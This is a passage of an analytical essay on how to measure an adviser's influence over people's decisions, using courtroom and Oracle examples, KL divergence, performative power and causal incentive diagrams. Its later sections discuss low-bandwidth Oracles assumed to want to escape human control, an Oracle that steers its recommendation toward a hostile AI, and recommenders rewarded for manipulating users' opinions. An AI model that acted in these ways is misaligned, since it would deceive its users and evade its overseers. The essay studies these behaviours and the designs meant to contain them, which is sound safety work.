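KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Let *P* be the judge's verdicts after the prosecutor's investigation, with 60 per cent convictions, and *Q* her verdicts without it, with none. KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite, because the formula divides 0.6 by zero. It would be infinite even if the investigation led her to convict only one defendant in a million. In the reverse direction, KL(Q ‖ P) is log₂(1 ÷ 0.4), or 1.32 bits. For the lie that makes her convict everyone, the divergence is infinite in both directions.

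With a slightly less extreme baseline, the divergence is finite but depends on a tiny probability. If the judge convicted one defendant in 1,000 without any answer, the divergence KL(P ‖ Q) would be 5.0 bits, and if she convicted one in a million it would be 11.0 bits. The shift rounds to 0.60 in both cases. Researchers could not distinguish those two baselines with an experiment of ordinary size.

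Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures. With the divergence in nats,

TV ≤ √( KL ÷ 2 )

The 1.32 bits in the courtroom example are 0.916 nats, so the shift can be at most 0.68, and it is 0.6. A small divergence therefore guarantees a small shift, but *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence* (2015) points out that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still have an arbitrarily large divergence.

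KL divergence is most useful when an adviser has many recipients, because it adds up over independent decisions. Suppose 100,000 people are each equally likely to vote yes or no, and an adviser raises each person's probability of voting yes to 50.1 per cent. The shift for each person is only 0.001, but the chance of a "yes" majority rises from about 50 per cent to about 74 per cent. The limit on harm still holds if the shift is measured over all the votes together, since the result depends on all of them. Adding up the individual shifts gives 100, which is no use as a limit because no shift can exceed 1. The divergences, however, add up from 0.000002 nats each to 0.2 nats in total, so by Pinsker's inequality the shift in the whole set of votes is at most 0.32.

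KL divergence and the shift in probability also differ in how they treat people who are nearly certain. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) uses KL divergence to study how far an AI system's recommendations can move when a question is framed differently. Reducing the probability of the system's usual choice to one half takes a divergence of at least 0.51 nats if it started at 0.9, 1.61 nats if it started at 0.99 and 2.76 nats if it started at 0.999. The probability shifts by 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 respectively. Applied to a recipient, KL divergence would reflect how much certainty the answer overcame, which might be useful for studying persuasion. The shift is the better guide for limiting harm, because the number of people who change their choice is almost the same in the last two cases.

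Neither measure depends on how far apart two actions are. If an adviser persuades a bank to raise every £10,000 loan to £10,001, the shift is 1, the same as if he had doubled them all. The Wasserstein distance does distinguish these cases, because it is the average distance that the actions have to move, which is £1 in the first case and £10,000 in the second. Gibbs and Su show that it is also an upper limit on the change in average payoff, provided the payoff changes by no more than one unit for each unit of distance. It works well for loans, doses and prices, but to use it for verdicts, someone would first have to decide how far a conviction is from an acquittal.

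### Actions or outcomes

People care about what happens to them, so it may seem better to measure the shift in outcomes than the shift in actions. If the answer affects the world only through what the recipient does, the outcomes in each state shift by no more than her actions do. *On the Contractivity of Privacy Mechanisms* (2018) gives a sharper bound, which it credits to Dobrushin. The shift in outcomes is at most the shift in actions times the largest total variation distance between the outcomes of any two actions, which is between 0 and 1.

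Suppose an appeal court frees one convicted defendant in five, chosen without regard to guilt, and never reverses an acquittal. The factor is 0.8, because a conviction leads to prison with probability 0.8 and an acquittal never does. The prosecutor's investigation shifts verdicts by 0.6, so it shifts imprisonment by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

This result requires the comparison to hold the state fixed. In the two-door example, the overall probabilities of her actions don't change, but her probability of winning rises by 0.5, so the overall shift in outcomes is larger than the overall shift in actions.

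The result also fails if the answer reaches people by another route. If a newspaper prints the prosecutor's accusation, a defendant may lose his job even though the judge acquits him. The result fails in a similar way if the record omits part of the action. An auditor who records only "convicted" or "acquitted" won't notice an answer that doubles every prison sentence.

When these problems don't arise, measuring actions has practical advantages. An auditor can observe a decision within minutes, while its consequences may take years to appear and may mix with those of many other events. If an answer causes only a small shift in a complete record of actions, the shift in outcomes must also be small.

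### Which baseline to use

A shift always compares the answer with something else, and the choice can change the result completely. Similar problems arise in research on low-impact AI, which tries to design systems that achieve a goal while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review the possible baselines there and find a fault in each:

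- If the baseline is the world as it was when the system started, the system has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway.
- If it is the world in which the system never acted, the system has a reason to reverse its earlier effects, even after people have come to depend on them.
- If it is the world in which the system stops acting now, stopping may itself do damage. A self-driving car that does nothing as it enters a bend will crash.

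These incentives arise only when somebody penalises the system for its impact. But the last fault affects any measurement of multi-step advice. For example, if a patient is halfway through reducing a medicine on an adviser's instructions, getting no answer today is very different from never having had an adviser.

Even for a single question, there are at least three possible baselines: silence, a neutral answer and the recipient's next-best source. Silence is the simplest. It corresponds to the baseline Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) use in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a world in which the AI never successfully switches on. To give this world a definite probability, they suggest sending the AI's switch-on signal through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

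Comparing an answer with silence can miss harm, because an answer can do harm by leaving things as they are. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, uses the example of an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. Some patients have a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. For them, any prediction above 70 per cent is wrong, because it brings extra care that lowers the risk to 20 per cent. The most accurate prediction is exactly 70 per cent, which brings no extra care, and 90 per cent of these patients die. If the unit would also have given no extra care without a prediction, the 70 per cent prediction does not change the death rate compared with silence. Compared with a prediction just above 70 per cent, it raises the death rate from 20 to 90 per cent.

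The baseline in Park's study is a neutral answer, the AI's recommendation under wording that leaves both options defensible. A trial of advice could set a similar baseline by giving one group a balanced summary of the facts. This would separate the effect of the adviser's slant from the effect of the information, but somebody has to decide what counts as balanced.

The next-best source is what the recipient would have used if the adviser hadn't been available. Suppose the judge would otherwise have hired an honest investigator who discovered the whole truth. The prosecutor's investigation then changes only the verdicts of the 30 innocent defendants who are convicted because of it. Its shift falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and its benefit falls from 0 to −0.3.

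Whether advice seems to help or harm can depend on the baseline. In Chen and colleagues' example, a doctor who can't run tests treats nobody, because treatment would do harm on average. Compared with this baseline, the AI causes a shift of 0.1 and raises the payoff by 0.300 per patient. Compared with a doctor who runs her own tests, it causes a shift of 0.156 and lowers the payoff by 0.064. A hospital deciding whether to buy the AI should use the second comparison if its doctors currently run tests. An investigator who wants to know whether a particular answer was slanted would learn more from a neutral baseline. The limit on harm holds for every baseline, but it only limits how much worse off people are than under that baseline.

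### Measures already in use

Psychologists have measured the influence of advice for decades by asking people a question, giving them advice and then asking again. Their standard measure is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses that a house is worth $100,000, hears an adviser's estimate of $200,000 and changes her guess to $150,000, the weight she gave the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it.

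Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, used this measure in experiments with more than 1,100 online workers. In the main experiments, participants dated paintings, recognised cities from photographs, spotted sarcasm in online posts or guessed people's incomes. All participants saw advice from the same source, but the researchers told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from people. Participants changed their answers more often after "AI" advice on paintings, cities and incomes, and after "human" advice on sarcasm. Among those who changed their answers, the label made little difference to the size of the change.

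A larger response usually meant a larger benefit in these experiments, because the advice was fairly accurate. On paintings, accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI and by 7.1 when it was labeled as coming from humans. But on sarcasm, people responded more often to the human label and gained 3.3 points with either label. Vodrahalli and colleagues attribute the equal gains to the larger number of sarcasm questions on which the advice was wrong.

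The weight of advice measures movement as a fraction of the gap between the first answer and the advice, not the size of the shift. Someone who moves the whole way to advice that is $1 away scores 1, while someone who moves $50,000 towards advice that is $100,000 away scores 0.5. Multiplying the weight by the gap gives the size of the movement. The ratio is undefined when the first answer already matches the advice, and it can become huge when the two are close. Researchers usually cap it at 1 for this reason, though Vodrahalli and colleagues capped it at 5 to include people whose final answers were more confident than the advice.

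Asking people for an answer before they get advice provides a baseline for each person, but people who have committed to an answer may be less willing to change it. The alternative is to compare a group that gets advice with a group that doesn't. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of earlier trials, uses both designs. When the data come from separate groups, it estimates how often people accepted the AI's recommendation and records a rate of zero if the advised group moved away from it. This makes sense for measuring acceptance, but it would discard a real effect when measuring shift, because advice that people react against still changes what they do.

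Researchers who train several AI programs to act together have developed measures closer to the shift. In Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the programs, called agents, play games in which they collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. An agent earns an extra reward for influencing the others. For a message *m* to another agent, the influence is

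KL( p(a | m) ‖ Σ_m′ p(a | m′) · p(m′) )

The first distribution describes what the other agent does after the message. The second describes what it would do on average over all the messages the sender might have sent, weighted by how likely each one was.

With this baseline, the prosecutor's investigation in the courtroom has an average influence of 0.97 bits, and the full truth has 0.88 bits. But the adviser who says "guilty" about everyone has an influence of zero, because he always sends the same message, so the average over his messages is that message. Measured by total variation distance from silence, his influence is the largest possible. The formula measures how much the recipient's actions depend on which message she gets, so it misses the effect of an adviser whose message never varies.

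In the experiments by Jaques and colleagues, agents with the extra reward collected more apples as a group. When agents exchanged messages, those more open to influence also tended to earn more themselves, with a correlation of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other, over 100 training conditions in each. The researchers suggest that this is because an agent can ignore any message and learns only from its own rewards, so a message will change its behaviour only if it is useful. They add that this may depend on repeated contact, in which an agent that sends unreliable messages loses its influence, and that lying might benefit the sender in a single encounter.

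The prosecutor example shows another gap in the argument. The judge gains nothing from the investigation, despite knowing exactly how it works and being free to ignore the prosecutor.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, measure influence on behaviour separately from its benefit. One measure is how much an agent's position and action change where another agent is likely to go next. The second, which they call the value of interaction, is how much the same position and action change the other agent's expected rewards. The researchers gave agents a bonus for one or the other and compared the results.

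In one test, two agents had to reach the room with the reward in a maze with four rooms and three doors. An agent standing on a switch could open one or more doors for its partner. In six pairings of switch and door, the switch opened the door, but only two of those pairings led to the reward. After 7,400 rounds of training, agents with a bonus for influencing movement still treated all three doors alike. Agents with a bonus for the value of interaction had come to favour the two pairings that mattered, and they performed better. But in a simpler maze, where every pairing helped to reach the goal, the bonus for influencing movement identified the important places sooner. So the simpler measure, influence on movement, is enough when all influence is useful, but it can't show whether that is the case.

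Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the papers on Oracles and low-impact AI, has suggested a measure for AI systems that make forecasts. A device erases some forecasts before anyone can read them and signals to the system that it has done so. Armstrong designed this mainly so that developers could reward an Oracle only for answers that nobody read. But developers can also ask the system to forecast the same event twice, first assuming that people will read the forecast and then assuming that the device will erase it. The difference between the two forecasts shows how much the event depends on people reading the answer, and so how manipulative the forecast might be.

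The measure is appealing because it needs no second group of people, but it depends on the accuracy of the system's own forecasts. In the intensive-care example, a forecaster that aims for accuracy predicts a 70 per cent risk of death if the unit will read the forecast and 90 per cent if nobody will. The measure therefore gives a shift of 20 points, but the true shift is zero because 90 per cent of the patients die in both cases. Comparing what actually happens after read and erased forecasts would be safer. If the device chooses at random which forecasts to erase, this comparison is a randomised trial with no forecast as its baseline.

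### Does the shift treat good advice as steering?

One objection is that good advice also causes a shift. A successful fire warning changes what everyone in the building does. In Armstrong's comparison, a forecast that saved lives would have a large gap and so would look potentially manipulative.

Defenders of the measure can accept this. The shift measures the size of an effect, as a dose measures the amount of a medicine, and neither shows whether the effect is good. The objection is stronger against a rule that caps the shift. Because the inequality limits gains as well as losses, a cap of 0.2 in the courtroom would stop the judge from gaining more than 0.2, even though the truth could bring her 0.3. A cap of 0.3 would permit the truth, but it would also permit a lie that made her convict 30 innocent people and free every guilty defendant, which would lower her payoff by 0.3.

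Measuring the benefit as well as the shift removes much of the ambiguity. With two options and a payoff of 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, the share of decisions that the answer corrected is (shift + benefit) ÷ 2, and the share that it spoiled is (shift − benefit) ÷ 2. Both are net figures within each state. The prosecutor's investigation corrected 0.3 of decisions and spoiled 0.3, while the believed lie corrected 0.3 and spoiled 0.7.

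### Does it treat trivial and grave changes alike?

Another objection is that the measure treats a shift of 0.5 in which film someone watches the same as a shift of 0.5 in whether she has an operation. The problem becomes worse if the measure covers everything that happens in the world. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that any action rearranges some atoms, and those changes spread. Small events can also have large, unforeseeable effects. In one of their examples, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and he goes on to decide a close election.

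Comparing probabilities solves the problem of the breakfast. If nobody could have predicted which way the apricots would influence the voter, each candidate's chance of winning is the same with either breakfast, so the measured shift in the result is zero. For the problem of the atoms, Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose describing the world by a list of perhaps billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and ignoring any difference that doesn't affect the list.

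One of their formulas takes the largest change in the probability of any single combination of these facts. Because there are so many combinations, this can miss a great deal. If the world would have been equally likely to end up in any of a billion combinations, and the AI makes it equally likely to end up in any of a different billion, the largest change for any single combination is one in a billion. The total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any group of combinations, is 1.

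Armstrong and Levinstein also propose taking a large set of payoff functions and measuring the largest change in the expected value of any of them. If the set contained every function with a range of 1, this would again be the total variation distance. They suggest restricting the set to functions that represent what people care about or might care about, which would exclude changes that matter to nobody.

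Any such restriction uses some knowledge of human values. Naiff and Goel argue that this is unavoidable, because a measure based only on physical size would rate a slight change in the planets' orbits as more important than the death of every human being. So the claim that the shift needs no knowledge of preferences is too strong. An auditor has to know which differences matter to anyone and roughly how much is at stake in each decision, *R*. She can then multiply each shift by *R*. A shift of 0.9 in a choice of film with £10 at stake comes to £9, while a shift of 0.05 in the purchase of a house with £50,000 at stake comes to £2,500.

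This still requires much less than measuring everyone's benefit. The auditor doesn't have to know which outcome each person wants or whose interests should come first. The prosecutor and the defendant disagree about what the verdict should be, but they could probably agree on how much is at stake.

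## The case for measuring the most an adviser could change

The benefit and the shift both describe answers an adviser has already given. A prosecutor who ordered only fair tests last year could still order the slanted test tomorrow.

The reachable range therefore covers every answer open to the adviser:

Reachable range = max over all available answers *s* of Shift(*s*)

A promise that an adviser will not do serious harm must cover answers that nobody has seen yet. The inequality in the previous section limits the harm from one answer to *R* times its shift. Replacing the shift with the reachable range gives a single limit that holds for every available answer.

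A good record is evidence that an adviser's future answers will rarely be harmful only if we assume that they come from the same process as the past ones. Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 answers and finds no harmful ones. Under that assumption, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is harmful. Her calculation no longer applies if the adviser can recognise the rare question where a harmful answer would benefit him, or if somebody changes his instructions.

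A short instruction can greatly change what a language model recommends. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), ten open-source models recommended a sponsored option 46.9 per cent of the time on average. When the user's message included an extra request of at most thirty tokens (words or pieces of words), the average fell to 1.0 per cent. The experiment did not study what people did with the recommendations, so it doesn't measure the reachable range. But an auditor who had seen only the conversations with the extra request would have greatly underestimated how often the models recommended the sponsored option without it.

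### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this kind for firms that run algorithms, such as a video platform. They had competition regulators in mind, who find it hard to say what market a digital platform belongs to and so how much power it has there. The formula is

P = sup_f (1 ÷ |U|) Σ_u E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

*U* is the set of participants. The data z(u) describe participant *u* under the firm's present conduct, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action *f* instead. The formula averages the distance between the two over all participants, and then takes the largest average over all the actions open to the firm. ("Sup" stands for supremum, which is the maximum whenever there is one.)

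The investigator chooses the participants, the data and the distance. To study viewers, she might let z(u) be the hours each person spends watching radical videos. To study video makers, she might let it be the length and subject of their videos.

If z(u) lists the probabilities of a person's possible choices and the distance is total variation, each term in the sum is the shift in one person's probabilities. Performative power is then a reachable range averaged over many people. Its baseline is what the firm does now, whereas the baseline in the courtroom example was silence.

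The choice of baseline matters less for the range than it did for the shift. Suppose an honest prosecutor currently reveals the whole truth. No honest investigation could make the judge wrong in more than 30 cases out of 100, because she can do that well by acquitting everyone. His range is therefore 0.3 measured from his present conduct, and 0.6 measured from silence. Hardt and colleagues prove that any two of a firm's actions lead to results at most 2P apart, because each result is at most P from the result of the firm's present conduct. In the courtroom, silence and the slanted test each differ from the truth in 30 verdicts and from each other in 60. Changing the baseline can therefore at most double or halve the range, as long as the adviser could adopt either baseline.

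Their main result about low power concerns a firm's motives. A platform that profits from predicting what people will watch can improve its predictions by learning, which means studying how people behave now. It can also steer people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that

loss from learning alone ≤ loss with the best possible steering + 4 × L × P

where *L* is the most the loss can change for each unit of distance in the data. Steering helps only because it changes the data. Since the data under any two actions are at most 2P apart, a change from one to the other alters the loss by at most 2LP, and the proof makes two such changes. If *L* is 1 and *P* is 0.01, steering can't reduce the loss by more than 0.04.

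Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare a firm with no performative power to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price. They also warn that a firm's power sets only an upper limit on what it can gain by using it, so a firm with a lot of power may still have little to gain. For an adviser rewarded for accurate forecasts, the result means that a small range of possible effects weakens the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies and limits the damage they could do.

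Hardt and colleagues then model what makes a firm powerful. In their model, people change their behaviour to get a good decision from an algorithm, as video makers do to get recommended. Power is greatest when a single firm can tailor its decisions to each person. A firm's power can't exceed a fixed multiple of how much better its service is than the next-best option. With two firms offering identical services, power can fall to zero, because people go to whichever treats them better. This requires that people switch freely and that the firms act separately, since firms that collude regain a monopolist's power. Second opinions should reduce an adviser's range for the same reason, though probably not by much if both opinions come from copies of the same AI model.

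### An experiment on search engines

An experiment can test only some of the actions open to a firm, so it can set a lower bound on performative power but not an upper bound. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study of search advertising, in which an advertisement got 0.0048 more clicks per display in the first position than in the second. The increase is about a fifth of the average click rate in the second position, and it means the search engine's power over clicks is at least 0.0048.

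Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment that grew out of the European Commission's case against Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Eighty-five volunteers installed a browser extension and used the web as usual for up to five months. At each search, the extension randomly either left the results page alone or rearranged it in one of six ways, such as swapping the first two results or hiding the advertisements. This took about 40 milliseconds and happened before the page appeared. The researchers kept 45,625 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

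Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43 to 24 per cent. Moving it down two places cut its share by 27 percentage points, so Google's power over clicks on that result was at least 0.27. The first result got the most clicks on average in every arrangement. But Google's own top choice got more clicks in first place than other results did there, so people were responding to the content as well as the position.

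The largest effect came from the 3.2 per cent of cases in which Google displayed a box of shopping offers. In those cases, demoting the top result by one place and adding the box and the advertisements reduced that result's clicks by 66 per cent.

The volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so the exact figures may not hold for the public, and a click is a much smaller commitment than a purchase. The researchers also kept their changes mild, partly because an experiment on Bing in the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week when users reacted to the worse results. The estimate of a firm's power depends heavily on which actions count as open to it. If Google could remove a result altogether, its power over clicks on the top result would be at least 0.43, which can be worked out without an experiment.

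A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on the adviser's influence, because a lower bound can prove that he has too much influence but not that he has little enough. The upper bound has to come from restricting his answers or from an argument about how the recipient reasons.

### Restricting the list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke take the first approach with a design they call the low-bandwidth Oracle. They assume the worst case, in which the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape from human control, and could say at least one thing that would let it escape. The designers therefore write a list of permitted answers in advance, leaving out anything that might lead to its release, and the Oracle can only choose from that list.

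An answer of *n* bits has at most 2ⁿ possible values. With 5 bits there are 32, so a person can read and think about each one before asking the question. If the only answers are "yes" and "no", Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either would let the Oracle escape. For longer answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and keeping answers shorter than that.

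This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the Oracle's honesty or past behaviour. The check covers everything the Oracle could say, as a guarantee requires.

The method does require the Oracle to care only about its reward for the present answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. Using several Oracles raises the same problem. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits and want to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits. If they ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second, they have checked 32 possible messages but will read one of 1,024 possible pairs. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this only if the designers can verify the first half, reward the first Oracle and shut it down before they consult the second.

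Checking also quickly becomes time-consuming. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to an Oracle, Stuart Armstrong suggests asking which of a million research projects to fund. The answer needs only 20 bits. But someone who spent ten minutes on each project and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 83 years to check them all.

The argument's weak point is that a single bit can settle a very serious matter. Armstrong and O'Rourke were trying to prevent escape, and for that purpose it is enough that neither "yes" nor "no" could persuade anyone to release the Oracle. But suppose someone asks whether a damaged reactor is safe to restart. "Yes" is right if the reactor is sound and disastrous if it isn't. She can't tell which by examining the answer in advance, because if she knew the reactor's state she wouldn't be asking. Checking answers beforehand catches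 those that would do harm whatever the facts are, but not those that do harm only because they are false.

One commenter on Armstrong's post gives a more extreme example. An Oracle has to recommend one of several actions, and a hostile AI that would give the Oracle its maximum reward is about to appear. If one of the actions would stop the hostile AI, the Oracle will recommend a different one.

A list is therefore safe only if the worst action it could lead to is tolerable in the worst state. A list of two well-tested medicines might meet this standard, but a list that includes restarting the reactor would not.

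### The limit on honest persuasion

The other approach leaves the adviser free to say anything and relies on the recipient's reasoning. Suppose she gives a claim a prior probability *p* and acts once her probability for it reaches a higher threshold *t*. If she updates correctly and knows how the adviser designed the evidence, the probability that she acts is at most *p* ÷ *t*, whatever evidence he designs.

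The proof uses the fact that her posteriors must average back to her prior. Adding up over all the answers she might hear,

p = Σₛ P(s) × P(claim is true | s)

Now drop the answers after which she doesn't act. The terms that remain add up to *p* at most. In each of them her probability for the claim is at least *t*, so together they come to at least *t* times the probability that she acts. Therefore

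t × P(she acts) ≤ p, and so P(she acts) ≤ p ÷ t

In the courtroom example, *p* is 0.3 and *t* is 0.5, so the limit is 0.6. The prosecutor's slanted investigation reaches that limit. A test built the same way reaches the limit for any other *p* and *t*.

| Prior (*p*) | Threshold (*t*) | Probability she acts if told the truth | Most that honest persuasion can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
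| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.333 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.011 |

If 30 in 100 defendants are guilty, a judge who convicts only when she is 90 per cent sure will convict at most 33 in 100. A demanding standard of proof therefore limits a slanted investigation to few more convictions than an accurate one would produce. An adviser is also very unlikely to persuade a recipient with such a standard of something she has good reason to think improbable.

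The limit doesn't depend on how clever the adviser is or how long he talks. The proof covers a conversation of many hours because it counts as one long answer.

The limit depends on her prior. Suppose the judge believes that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty when the true figure is 10 per cent. She still convicts whenever the prosecutor's slanted test returns "guilty", which it does for all the guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent ones. She therefore convicts 48.6 per cent of defendants. If she had correctly believed that 10 per cent were guilty, the limit would have been 20 per cent.

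### Recipients who simply trust the adviser

The proof fails for a recipient who takes the adviser at his word. Suppose the judge thinks the adviser reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for only one innocent defendant in ten. When she hears "guilty", she raises her probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.81 and convicts. If he actually reports "guilty" for everyone, she convicts everyone. Her probability after his reports then averages 0.81 instead of 0.3, so the first line of the proof is false. The reachable range is 1, as it is for the believed lie in the courtroom table.

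Researchers could run a trial to test whether people understand their adviser. If they do, their average confidence over a large and varied set of claims, some true and some false, should be about the same after his advice as before. If it rises, they are giving him more credit than he deserves, or they started with the wrong priors. In either case, nobody can rely on the limit on his influence.

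Most groups of recipients will be mixed. Suppose that half the judges believe whatever the prosecutor says and the other half reason correctly. If he has to use one investigation for all of them, he can win convictions in at most 60 cases out of 100, because reporting "guilty" every time would persuade only the trusting half. If he can tell the judges apart, he can lie to the trusting ones and run the slanted test for the others, winning convictions in 80 cases out of 100. This illustrates Hardt and colleagues' result that personalisation increases power. A chatbot that remembers its users can do this more easily than a newspaper columnist, who has to tell everyone the same thing.

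### Most advisers never use their full range

Every pharmacist could hand over a lethal dose, but almost none ever do. When recipients are trusting, an adviser who can say anything has a range close to 1, whether he is honest or a fraud. The range therefore doesn't help in choosing between advisers, and it may make ordinary advice look alarming. Hardt and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own measure, performative power. They treat it as a sign of potential harm that calls for investigation, and say that it takes further argument to conclude that a firm does harm.

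Defenders can reply that we can use the range to decide where to put safeguards. Pharmacies have licences and second checks because a mistake or a crime there could kill someone, and that risk would be a good reason for these safeguards even if every pharmacist were honest.

How much the worst case matters depends on the stakes. If an adviser gives the worst possible answer to one question in 10,000, the expected loss is at most a penny per question when £100 is at stake, but up to one life per question when 10,000 lives are at stake. With stakes that high, we could ignore how much the adviser could change only if we had very strong evidence that it almost never gives such an answer.

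It also matters whether people can recover from bad advice. Performative power measures the largest effect a firm could have at one time. The Bing experiment suggests that a firm that used all its power would soon lose customers, since someone who gets useless shopping results can switch to another search engine next week. But an adviser who needs to mislead people only once, about something they can't undo, doesn't have to worry about his reputation.

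### What a narrow range costs

Armstrong writes that the safety of restricted Oracles "comes at a price", since people can no longer ask whatever they like or clarify what they mean in a long discussion. Restricting an adviser to a short list of answers can also make it much less useful. Suppose there are 1,024 options, exactly one of them is right, and the recipient has no idea which. A perfect adviser with 1,024 possible answers would always lead her to the right one. If it had only 32 possible answers, she would end up choosing from at most 32 options, so her chance of being right would be at most about 3.1 per cent.

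Cutting the list from 1,024 to 32 removes nearly all the benefit but may leave the worst case unchanged, because an adviser who wants the recipient to take one particular harmful option needs only one answer to recommend it. It would be better to remove the options that could do unacceptable harm, however many that leaves.

Requiring stronger evidence narrows the range with less loss of accuracy, but only where strong evidence exists. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 defendants are guilty, and the best available test gives a "guilty" result for all of them and for 75 innocent defendants. A "guilty" result is then right 80 per cent of the time. A judge who convicts on this result reaches a just verdict in 925 cases. If a rule requires her to be 90 per cent sure before convicting, she acquits everyone and is right in 700. The rule reduces the adviser's reachable range with this test from 0.375 to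 0. It protects the 75 innocent people from conviction, but it also lets the 300 guilty ones go free.

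## The case for asking why the adviser chose the answer

Suppose a forecaster warns a riverside campsite of a flood, and 60 of the 100 campers leave. On another night, a thief who wants to rob empty tents sends the same warning, and again 60 campers leave. The river happens to flood on both nights. The two warnings caused the same shift in the campers' behavior and benefited them equally, and the two senders had the same range of influence available through other messages. The forecaster and the thief therefore get the same score on benefit, shift and reachable range.

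On a dry night, the forecaster would have sent nothing, but the thief would still have sent the warning. The value of information would reflect this difference if we averaged it over many nights, but we would need to know what each sender will say on future nights. Knowing why a sender chose his answer helps us predict what he will say.

An adviser's reason for choosing an answer matters most when a few answers would be disastrous. Suppose two advisers have the same reachable range, and one possible answer in a million would persuade an engineer to make an irreversible mistake. An adviser who picks answers for reasons unrelated to the mistake will give that answer about once in a million questions, while one who gains from the mistake and picks answers for their effect will give it every time.

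This view has one version based on what the adviser stood to gain by influencing the recipient, and another based on whether the answer worked by bypassing her reasoning. The two can give different results. The prosecutor chose his slanted investigation purely for its effect on the verdict, but it doesn't bypass the judge's reasoning, because she knows how it works and reasons correctly. Conversely, an AI that learned to write from human text might bypass a reader's reasoning by exaggerating a danger simply because people often do, without gaining anything from the reader's reaction.

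### What the adviser gains by moving the recipient

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to work out what a decision-maker has reason to influence. In these diagrams, an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. One variable is the decision, at least one is the decision-maker's payoff, and the rest are facts about the world.

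The example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The simplest version of the diagram has three variables: posts, opinions and clicks. One arrow runs from posts to clicks, because people click on what interests them. Another runs from posts to opinions and a third from opinions to clicks, because posts can change what people think and so what they click on next.

The value of control of a variable is how much more the decision-maker could gain if he could also set that variable as he liked:

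Value of control of X = (best expected payoff if he can set X) − (best expected payoff if he can't)

The prosecutor's best expected payoff is 0.6. If he could write the verdict himself, it would be 1, so the value of control over the verdict is 0.4. A positive value of control doesn't mean that he can influence the verdict. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation even if it had no way to bring that about.

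The instrumental control incentive corrects for this by counting only the influence that the decision can really have. Let X_d be the value that X would take after some other decision *d*. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy π*,

E_π*[ U with X set to X_d ] ≠ E_π*[ U ]

where U is the payoff and both averages take what the decision-maker has observed as given. Everything except X, and whatever X affects, stays as it was.

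Suppose the system shows someone ten political posts, which make her angrier, and she clicks on eight. She would have clicked on five of the same posts if her opinions had been what they would be after seeing ten apolitical posts instead. Three clicks therefore came from changing her opinions. If political posts are the system's best choice, it has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions.

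Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the payoff. A weather forecaster paid for accuracy may empty the beach with his forecast, but no such chain runs through people's behaviour, because staying indoors doesn't change the weather. The definition deliberately excludes such side effects, so an adviser can cause a large shift without any incentive to cause it. The chain does exist for someone paid for accurate forecasts of company profits, because investors react to the forecast and their reaction affects the profit.

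The test is better at ruling out a motive to influence the recipient than at establishing one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that a diagram can establish only the absence of an instrumental goal, because a chain of arrows shows that influence might help the adviser, not that it does. Everitt and colleagues add that the method requires knowing the arrows and can't compare the strength of two incentives.

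Designers can also use the test to remove an incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system then gains nothing by changing her opinions, but it still has an incentive to show her posts she would like. The prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts, so they propose training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies the same test to what it calls "delicate" parts of the world, which a system should have no incentive to influence.

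Carey and colleagues warn that removing the incentive to influence one variable achieves little if another variable is a proxy for it. For example, a chatbot that isn't rewarded for changing users' opinions might still be rewarded for long conversations. If angry people talk for longer, it has almost the same reason to make them angry.

### An Oracle that gains nothing when people read its answer

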